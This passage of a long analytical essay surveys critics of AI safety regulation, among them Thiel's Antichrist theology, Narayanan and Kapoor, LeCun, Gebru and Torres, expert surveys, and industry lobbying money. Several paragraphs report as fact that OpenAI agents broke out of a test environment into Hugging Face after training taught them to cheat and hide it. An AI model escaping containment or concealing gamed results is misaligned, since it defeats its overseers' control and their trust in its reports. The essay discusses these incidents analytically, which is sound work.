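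Much of this comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933 and revived interest in the katechon. The writer Jay Michaelson, quoting the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, says Schmitt feared "the satanic unification of the world". Thiel learned of Schmitt's ideas decades ago through Palaver, who criticized them.

Thiel adopted the view of his friend René Girard, a French thinker who taught at Stanford, that apocalyptic violence comes from people and not from God. On this view, the prophecies are predictions of what people will probably do once they have immensely powerful weapons and nothing sacred restrains their use. This lets Thiel apply them to missiles and AI without claiming to know God's plans.

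Some other readers of Girard reject Thiel's use of his work. Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, traces the katechon to archaic religion rather than Christianity. In an earlier article, he argued that Girard feared a new union of church and state and thought sincere Christian practice was enough of a restraint. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* makes the related objection that Girard spent his career exposing sacred violence, so his work cannot be used to make a violent political order holy.

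### Whom Thiel named

Accounts differ about whom Thiel has called "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In a sentence from the San Francisco lectures that both Reason (2025) and Michaelson quote, he applies the label to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg. He says they "argue for world government to stop science". The Washington Post's summary applied the label more broadly, to critics of technology or AI in general. Gizmodo quotes him saying on 15 September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He was describing a type of person, but unfairly, since Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, not all science.

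Michaelson also lists Marc Andreessen among the people Thiel named but quotes nothing to support it. Andreessen would be a strange choice, since he calls slowing AI a form of murder. Bernie Sanders did come up in the Hoover interview, two years before he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. Benson's villain is a socialist senator from Vermont, which Thiel said had made him "a little bit nervous".

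The evidence that Thiel has accused the pope is weaker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that "recent reporting" suggests Thiel has extended the argument to Leo XIV, but does not identify the reporting. Lichtenberg also presents Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, as a portrait of a technology regulator, but the essay does not mention Leo, Yudkowsky, Thunberg or regulators. It claims that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who promoted a shared ethic for all religions as a path to world peace.

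VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* agrees that Benedict's interest in the end times is easy to show. But the remarks Thiel and Wolfe quote are about a society turning against Christianity, and they don't support the idea that Benedict would have seen the Antichrist in an AI safety agency.

### Would safety rules lead to a world state?

Safety advocates can accept Thiel's account of the dangers, and most people would share his horror of a permanent world tyranny. Free-market writers already fear a state powerful enough to stop AI. Thiel has to show that fear of catastrophe is likely to produce such a state on a world scale.

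The nuclear age, Thiel's main example, barely supports his argument. People feared nuclear war for decades, but rival governments responded with treaties, inspections and their own large arsenals, and the United Nations never became a world government. Thiel could reply that AI needs tighter control than the bomb, because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium while a programmer needs only a computer.

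Thiel's fear of surveillance would be justified if anyone could build a catastrophic AI system at home. For now, training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre, so his objection, like the free-market version of it, applies much more strongly to a worldwide halt than to the laws in California and New York. If dangerous training became possible on cheaper machines, inspectors enforcing a halt would have to search more and more places, although governments might agree by treaty to each inspect their own territory.

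Thiel also describes how global control could arise without a formal world government. In the New York Times interview, he said other countries defer to American regulators on new drugs and nuclear reactors, so those agencies in effect regulate the whole world. A strict American AI agency might acquire the same influence. But those countries can stop deferring whenever they like, whereas nobody could leave the world state Thiel fears. China already has its own AI rules and is unlikely to adopt American ones out of deference.

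Thiel does not reject every international agreement either. He told the Hoover Institution that the world could not simply undo globalisation. He also said that people who do not believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they would hold out for better terms. By the same reasoning, sceptics of global control could negotiate an AI treaty with narrow powers and an expiry date.

The argument also overlooks how unregulated AI could lead to tyranny. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might use it to dominate everyone else. According to Reason, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology. A law that kept such power divided or open to inspection would be, in Thiel's own terms, a katechon, a force that holds back the Antichrist.

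Thiel assumes that a permanent tyranny would be about as bad as a technological catastrophe. On that assumption, a rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. To take invented numbers, a reporting law that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 and raises the chance of tyranny by 1 in 100,000 is clearly worthwhile, but a global halt that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100 and raises the chance of tyranny by 1 in 50 is not. Thiel says such probabilities are hard to measure because there is only one world. That is fair, but it applies to both dangers, and he has given no reason to think that the laws actually passed would fail this test.

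Instead, he suggests worrying much more about the Antichrist because nobody else does. Other people's neglect of a danger is a good reason to study it, but doesn't make it more likely.

The charge that warning about Armageddon serves the Antichrist would also apply to Thiel, who travels the world lecturing on the apocalypse. He told the Hoover Institution that people who worry about existential risk are open to criticism for "not being apocalyptic enough", because most of them worry about only one danger. He could answer that he warns people to avoid a world state, while others do it to create one. The charge would then apply only to people who want a world state, whereas Amodei asks for cooperation between governments and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a national law.

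### Religious readers and the Vatican

Joe Lonsdale gives the most sympathetic reading of Thiel's argument in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years. He treats the Antichrist and the katechon as models for thinking about modern dangers, and says readers need not expect a literal seven-headed beast. Lonsdale, who is Jewish, finds the same warning in the Hebrew Bible, where empires that try to rule the whole earth violate God's order. He most values Thiel's point that a protector can become a tyrant. He thinks this could happen to America if it imposed a single order on the world, and to what he calls "safetyism", the promise to save people from AI.

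This version does not depend on prophecy, and its warning about emergency powers is sound. But a warning that any protector may become a tyrant applies to every use of state power, including the army, so it gives no particular reason to oppose AI rules. Lonsdale also argues that Thiel deserves a hearing because he was early to invest in Facebook and to back Trump. One reader commented that success in investing is not a good reason to trust someone about the end of the world.

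Critics who take the Bible seriously say Thiel misreads it. Michaelson points out that in 1 Thessalonians, the people who say "peace and safety" have ignored the warnings and think all is well; they don't speak for the Antichrist. The righteous are the ones who expect the end. If anything, the passage favors people who warn about AI over people who call those warnings exaggerated. Michaelson also reads the increase of knowledge in Daniel 12 as a spread of confusion and error, not scientific progress.

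Farrow objects to the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. In the Bible, the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there, so nobody could avoid one by accepting the other. Farrow also notes that Thiel and Wolfe say almost nothing about wanting Christ to return, which for Paul was the point of the prophecies. Thiel can reply that he uses the texts for political insight and leaves their fulfilment to God, but he would then have to give up most of the authority that the word "Antichrist" gives his argument.

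In March 2026 Thiel took his lectures to Rome. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, described Thiel's theories as a "radicalization" of Western values such as individuality and competition. Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, wrote that Thiel would call anyone who limits progress the Antichrist and would replace democracy with rule by a very rich elite. *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026) reports that Leo XIV and the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas distanced themselves from his interpretation.

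None of this is a formal condemnation. Benanti did ask in the title of his essay whether Thiel should be burned at the stake, according to *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*, an article in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel. Thiel later wrote in First Things that a priest who had not attended his talk had publicly asked this, and he described the heresy in question as political, an offence against "the liberal consensus".

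### Conviction or justification

Lichtenberg argues that Thiel's theology is too convenient. Thiel has spent 30 years attacking regulation on political and economic grounds, and the Antichrist he describes resembles everyone who might limit Palantir or the AI companies he has backed. Lichtenberg does not call Thiel insincere, but thinks the theology gives his old political commitments "a cosmic mandate" and closes the debate, since nobody can bargain in good faith with the Antichrist's servants.

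The dates partly support him. Thiel's essay "The Education of a Libertarian" appeared in 2009. According to Dolgert's *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (2026), the essay described democracy as a threat and put its hope for freedom in cyberspace, settlements at sea and outer space. Thiel was already looking for places beyond the reach of governments, and a world state would leave none. His public case about the Antichrist came much later. He discussed Schmitt, the katechon and a neglected existential risk with the economist Tyler Cowen in the 21 February 2024 episode of Conversations with Tyler.

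Thiel knew Girard at Stanford and encountered Schmitt's work decades ago, so he did not invent his theology to fight the AI bills of 2025. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, suggest that the San Francisco lectures were timely because investors feared that an AI bubble was about to burst. Thiel's conversation with Cowen took place a year and a half before those lectures, so the bubble is unlikely to explain the theology. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* also doubts the reverse explanation, that Girard's ideas caused Thiel's right-wing politics.

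Thiel's theology also changes what he says about economics. When the Hoover Institution asked him why technology had slowed, he first gave the answer he always likes to give "as a libertarian", that the government regulates too much. He then said that fear was a more important explanation, because people had sensed that science was a trap and that going slowly might be safer than racing towards Armageddon. He wondered whether faster progress would have destroyed the world by now. It would be surprising for an opponent of regulation to admit this if he wanted only a religious excuse for his investments.

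Relaxed AI rules would probably help the AI companies Thiel has backed. But he has also invested in Palantir, which sells surveillance technology to governments, and his fear of a state that monitors every keystroke gives him reason to be uneasy about that business. He could argue that surveillance by one country among many is different from surveillance by a world state, but profiting from the first makes his horror of the second less persuasive. According to a Gizmodo headline, Thiel once funded Yudkowsky, so he has not always been hostile to AI safety work.

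Thiel's theology most likely expresses and strengthens a fear of government that he held long before it. He appears to believe what he says, but he would probably oppose strict AI regulation even without the theology.

### The "doomer cult"

Critics also compare AI safety to a religion. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen called the people who warn of catastrophe a cult and placed them in a long Western tradition of movements that expect the world to end soon. AI safety does resemble these movements. A superhuman intelligence takes the place of God, a small group claims to understand what is coming, and its members give money or change careers to prevent it. In some versions, a well-made AI would also bring a kind of paradise without disease or death.

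Andreessen's strongest evidence is that he cannot find a test that believers in AI doom would accept. If they treat each new AI ability as a sign of doom and each quiet year as a reprieve, nothing could prove them wrong. Crowds have also been mistaken about the end of the world many times. Thiel mentions a liberal theologian who, in about 1780, recommended apocalyptic literature mainly as a reminder of the madness of crowds.

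Thiel's example, however, also suggests that a danger can be real even if it resembles a biblical prophecy. The old stories of fire raining from heaven seemed absurd in 1780, but by the 1960s two governments had missiles that could make it happen. Whether AI is dangerous likewise depends on what the systems can do, and some warnings about them are specific enough to test. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI agents might break out of the limits set for them, and OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, though that was very far from the end of the world.

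Many of the people warning about AI also had ordinary academic or industrial careers first, as Hinton and Bengio did, so the word "cult" fits them badly. It is a fairer criticism of anyone who is certain of doom or treats doubt as disloyalty, which people outside a movement usually notice more easily than its members do.

Advocates of faster development use religious language too. Andreessen's manifesto repeats "We believe" like a creed and ends with a list of "patron saints". Verdon's movement, effective accelerationism, says it aims to follow the "will of the universe". Some of this is a joke, but the hopes behind it can be serious. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that modern science once competed with Christianity's promise of resurrection, and he cited the cosmists, a movement in revolutionary Russia that wanted to use science to raise the dead. Farrow complains that today's technology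 entrepreneurs promise to make death optional. Sam Havelock, a former Navy SEAL who commented on Lonsdale's essay, thinks superhuman AI would itself be the false god of Revelation.

### Religious support for regulation

The Catholic Church has called for stricter controls on AI. In his message for the January 2024 World Day of Peace, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI, which is close to what Thiel fears. Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution. Leo XIII had responded to the first one with a letter on workers' rights. Bove reports that Leo XIV urged people in December 2025 to "pause and reflect" on what AI might do to children and on how to direct it to the common good.

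These popes talk more about human dignity, work, children and war than about extinction, so they are only partial allies of the safety movement. But their position is hard to fit into Thiel's scheme, because they want international rules and don't want to abolish nations. Catholic teaching includes the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest body able to solve a problem should solve it. Michaelson thinks caution about AI is prudence, a traditional Christian virtue.

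Peter Robinson, who interviewed Thiel for Hoover, raised subsidiarity with him, the principle of leaving smaller matters to smaller bodies. Robinson cited Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor who favours large-scale government if it follows that principle and rests on Christian ethics. Thiel replied that subsidiarity would not survive in practice, because something like nuclear weapons control "has to all be at the top echelon" and the city of Palo Alto will not decide it. Thiel is right that a city will not decide it, but nearly 200 national governments operate at a level between a city and a world state.

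## Disbelief in the risk, and other priorities

Thiel thinks AI could bring disaster, but many other critics of AI safety advocacy do not. Some think the advocates are wrong about the technology, and others think the advocacy takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. People who hold either view can still support regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the safety movement's fiercest critics, wants the law to make AI companies disclose what data they train on. Yann LeCun, who also dismisses fears of extinction, spoke out against SB 1047.

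### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades while people stayed in charge. In a guide to the essay that September, they wrote that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

"AI as Normal Technology", a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI research from the slower work of turning it into products and getting people to use them. A company can release a model in a day, but a hospital has to test it, train staff to use it and answer for the model's mistakes. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from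 electric power, because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to catastrophe. They argue that an AI system's intelligence gives it power over the world only if people hand it that power, and they expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI and limiting what it can reach. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with a major one. Safety researchers worry instead about a system that behaves well in minor tasks because it is waiting for a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against such a system with protections outside the model, which work even if the model's goals are bad.

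They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those few fail. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage. For example, a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud. They also want governments to fund research on AI risks and monitor how AI fails in use.

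In November 2025 they published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and some of his colleagues. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do virtually everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are useful. So they mainly disagree about how soon such systems will come and how fast those systems could gain real power. The normal-technology view doesn't require opposing a law like SB 53.

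The argument from slow adoption does not account for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did not need hospitals or factories to adopt them, because OpenAI was already running them on powerful computers that were connected to the outside world through a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that containment failed and that engineers know how to improve it. But their view then depends on developers taking containment seriously, which a law could require.

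### The Breakthrough Journal

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* appeared in November 2026 in the Breakthrough Journal, which is published by a think tank that supports nuclear power and criticises environmental alarm. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The essay's two writers claim no expertise in AI. They draw instead on years of separating real environmental dangers from exaggerated ones, which taught them that new risks usually look a lot like old ones.

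They see little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. On their account, OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured test environment, with its usual commercial safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

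The comparison with test flights is good, but a prototype that crashes into a neighbouring town is a serious accident even if no airline has bought it. The writers also seem to concede more than they realise when they explain how the agents learned to cheat. Many safety researchers would give the same explanation and call the result misalignment, because the training produced behaviour its designers did not want. The danger these researchers describe does not require consciousness or volition.

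The writers call misalignment "incoherent" because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The usual answer is to call the first case misuse and the second misalignment. Their other complaint, that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow, is harder to answer. Armies are already building AI weapons to kill people, so even "do not kill" is not a value everyone wants built in.

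The Breakthrough writers also object to treating extinction as the test of whether AI is safe. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people. It thought AI might secretly produce greenhouse gases potent enough to end human life. The Breakthrough writers ask why an AI that could take over enough industry to do that could not build more warheads. They want governments to prepare for disasters well short of extinction, especially those in which people misuse AI. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe is already far below extinction.

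Practical obstacles also make some scientists doubt the extinction scenarios. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Even with a person doing the physical work, the biology would be difficult. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. He said that every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be too. However, Larsen was imagining an AI far more capable than today's, which might get more of the steps right.

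### LeCun's technical doubts

LeCun's disbelief rests on his view that language models cannot produce human-level intelligence. They predict text one piece at a time, and he thinks such a system has no model of the physical world and cannot really plan. In 2024 he wrote that people should find the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying urgently about controlling machines smarter than humans. He has compared demands for AI safety to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had built one.

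One of his arguments is mathematical. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step and cannot recover, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula's weak assumption is that the system cannot recover from a mistake. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, the error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the 1,000-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time. Models that check their work have made such recovery common, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a long series of steps. The formula therefore does not show that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, though LeCun may still be right that they won't.

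He also argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, traces that wish to evolution, which shaped humans as social animals competing for rank, and argues that a machine would have it only if someone built it in. This is a good reply to films about robot uprisings, but an agent with no such wish can still break into a computer because doing so helps with its task, as the Breakthrough writers' account of Hugging Face suggests.

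LeCun would regulate products that use AI but not research. He doubts that any dangerous system is in sight. If he is right, advocates are raising a false alarm, and a law on frontier models would burden research for no benefit. His doubts are much less relevant to someone worried about criminals using existing models.

### Present harms and "TESCREAL"

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that people can already measure. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Gebru later left Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models and founded a research institute. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, she and three of her co-authors on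 that paper replied that its talk of powerful "digital minds" distracted from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that enforce transparency and hold companies accountable.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this complaint into a history of ideas in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap in members and donors, and many followers hope that technology will transform humanity and fill space with people. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that people racing to build superhuman AI and people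 who fear it want the same utopia and disagree only about how to reach it safely.

This explains why they treat safety advocates and AI companies as allies even when the two are fighting over a bill. It also points to a real moral danger, that someone who gives enormous weight to trillions of possible future people may care too little about those alive now. But using it as evidence that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy, because whether an AI agent can escape a test environment does not depend on what Huxley believed. The history also fits latecomers such as Hinton and Bengio badly, and people can be afraid of dying without wanting a future in space.

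Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that people should build narrow systems instead of general ones. Someone campaigning for a halt could accept this whole argument. Ethics critics oppose the safety advocates, but their arguments often imply stricter limits on frontier developers than most of those advocates propose.

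A newer version of the critique criticizes the whole field's choice of topics, including its work on discrimination. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the documents of seven leading families of AI models and the papers at major AI conferences for words connected with various risks. They found plenty about false information, discrimination and criminal use, but only ten of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health, such as loss of skills or addiction to a chatbot. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that companies neglect addiction partly because they profit when people keep using the product, and they call for regulation and public information campaigns.

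Their counts also cast doubt on the older complaint that fear of catastrophe dominates AI research. False information and discrimination were the most common safety topics at the main conferences, well ahead of malicious use. However, the counts come from a keyword search that had no category for loss of control, so they don't show how much research addresses extinction risk.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

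Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

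Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias and false information. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones throughout.

This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about another. But participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics are talking about years of coverage. The critics are also talking about newspaper space, research grants and legislators' time, which are limited. A senator can worry about both discrimination and extinction and still have time for only one bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act paired new duties on catastrophic risk with a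 three-year freeze on state laws. A bargain like that could remove existing protections even if no voter were distracted.

Experts don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five harms they expected to be most severe over the next five years included dangerous capabilities and weapons, which safety advocates stress, and false information and the centralisation of power, which their critics stress. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The study defined catastrophe broadly, as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

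### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, provides the best-known figures on how many experts share the advocates' fears. It surveyed AI researchers for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

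The main question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. Because the question included disempowerment, a respondent could give a high probability while expecting everyone to survive.

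The low response rate is a serious limitation because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a nearly identical question, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The AI Impacts sample was much broader, and in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues described significant steps to reduce and measure bias in the 2023 round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader attributes much of the doubt about its methods to misunderstandings.

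Even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation thought the risk was negligible, about 760 people who had published at leading venues gave it at least a 10 percent chance. That is too many to dismiss as a fringe, but it doesn't show that half of all AI researchers agree with them. Staff at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

The wording of questions also affects the answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the third survey, in 2023, saying that a question about extinction encourages people to take it seriously. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to that survey, depending on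 the wording, gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a deeper objection, that there is no data from which to calculate the risk. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could repeat his sums. Nobody has such records for civilisations that built superhuman AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become religious ones. Both are right that "10 percent" is a judgement and not a measurement, but a confident "zero" is a judgement too, so the lack of data supports uncertainty more than disbelief.

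The researchers worried more about present harms. When asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in a separate survey named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Someone can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening and still worry more about other problems.

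### Disbelief as a cause or an excuse

People may also doubt the danger because they dislike the proposed remedies. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists then at Duke University, called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper of the same name. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then read about a regulatory remedy, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others read about a free-market remedy, such as innovation in green technology.

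The remedy has no bearing on how much the planet will warm, yet only 22 percent of Republicans who read about a remedy based on regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent of those who read about a free-market remedy. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy. But the effect can occur on both sides of politics. In another study, about violent burglaries, people who favoured gun control played down how common the crime was when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

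Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on AI, though one would be easy to run. All participants would read the same evidence about AI risk, and each group would then read about a different remedy: a worldwide halt, a licensing agency, compulsory insurance or public money for defensive technology. If free-market conservatives believed the evidence less when a halt followed it, solution aversion would explain part of their disbelief. The experiment should also include safety advocates, who might find the risk more convincing when the remedy was something they already wanted.

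This explanation is untested, and it fits some critics better than others. Andreessen and his allies loathe regulation, the usual remedy, and Campbell and Kay found that people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike its remedy. Gebru, Khlaaf, and Chalkidis and Søgaard all want regulation, so dislike of it cannot be their reason. They might dislike another part of the remedy, such as more money and influence for organisations linked to effective altruism. The Breakthrough writers accept that governments have to deal with real risks from AI, but long experience of opposing one kind of alarm may have made them quick to reject another.

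Narayanan, LeCun and Gebru all held the core of their present views years before SB 1047, so none of them invented those views to defeat it. In 2019, Narayanan gave a widely read talk on "AI snake oil", products that claim to predict what they cannot. LeCun dismissed the fear of domination the same year, when he worked for Facebook and did not yet have his own company to protect. Gebru was measuring bias in commercial software in 2018. Early opinions can be biased too, but the bills of 2024 and 2025 could not have been the cause.

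Researchers can also believe AI is dangerous and still not want to slow it down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if worldwide AI progress were faster, 29 percent if it stayed at its current speed, and 34 percent if it were slower. In the same survey, 51 percent put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the two questions went to similar groups, at least a sixth of respondents saw a serious risk but did not prefer a slowdown. They may have thought that AI would save more lives than it endangered, or that a slowdown would not help.

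*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since the earlier survey, but the two results can't show this because the earlier survey asked about global progress rather than frontier development.

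## Company interests and political money

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025, a month after the Senate refused to block state AI laws. Its biggest donors run AI companies or invest in them. Many people therefore think that money explains the opposition to safety rules better than its leaders' stated concerns about liberty, China or the Antichrist. Part of this explanation is unusually easy to check because American law requires super PACs to disclose their donors and spending.

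### What companies and investors could lose

A frontier developer earns most from a new model before its rivals catch up, which Ball estimated takes a few months. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model would bring in $6 billion over its first six months. If the government took four weeks to approve it, the company would lose about $900 million of those sales, whereas writing and publishing safety reports might cost $10 million a year. The company would lose less if every rival had to wait just as long, because it would keep its head start.

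Liability would burden a developer even in years when nothing went wrong, because shareholders, lenders and insurers would account for the risk of a ruinous judgment. If the chance of a $100 billion judgment were 1 in 1,000 each year, a shareholder should treat it as a yearly cost of $100 million.

Investors have most to fear from a halt, because much of an AI company's value lies in profits it has not yet made. An investor who wants a yearly return of *r* will pay less for a profit the longer it takes to arrive. If a halt delays all of a company's profits by *T* years, the company loses this share of its value:

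1 − 1 / (1 + *r*)ᵀ

If investors require a 25 percent annual return, a one-year halt cuts a company's value by a fifth. A company worth $500 billion would lose $100 billion, and an owner of 1 percent would lose $1 billion. That owner would expect to gain from giving $25 million to a super PAC if the gift lowered the chance of a halt by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The same gift makes little sense against a law like SB 53. A reporting duty that costs the company $10 million a year costs the 1 percent owner only $100,000. Selfish investors should spend heavily against halts, approval queues and broad liability, and hardly anything against safety reports. Yet Leading the Future's best-known target, Alex Bores, had championed a reporting law, though he had also pushed for a tougher version. The commercial explanation fits this better if donors expect mild laws to lead to strict ones. They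 have some reason to, since Amodei supported SB 53 and little more than a year later asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

Other businesses would gain or lose from different rules.

| Business | Rules likely to cost it most | Rules it could easily accept |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of closed frontier models | Approval before release, broad liability, a halt | Reports it already writes |
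| Open-weight developer | Liability for later users, a duty to shut down copies | Limits on particular uses of AI |
| Chip maker | Limits on exports, data centres or the size of training runs | Reporting duties for developers |
| Venture investor | A halt, or liability that discourages open-weight models | Rules that exempt start-ups |

Company interests often conflict. Anthropic has lobbied for export controls that cost Nvidia sales, and a duty to monitor users would favour closed models over open-weight ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert who warned against treating the industry as one body, since companies join policy debates "with different motivations". AI companies disagree with one another about the law, as would be expected if interest drives their positions.

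### The industry's case for one national law

Industry groups say they object more to having many different laws than to regulation itself. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future wants a single set of light national rules that overrides state laws. A developer trains one model and sells it in every state. If each state defined a safety incident differently and set its own reporting deadline, the company might have to file several reports on one event while still investigating it. Schruers adds that small companies can least afford to keep track of the different requirements.

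The industry's argument about a "patchwork" of state laws is sensible, but for frontier models the patchwork is mostly a prediction about what other legislatures will do. The argument would be decisive if one state required what another prohibited, but the frontier laws passed so far do not conflict in that way. New York's lawmakers moved the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and where state laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere.

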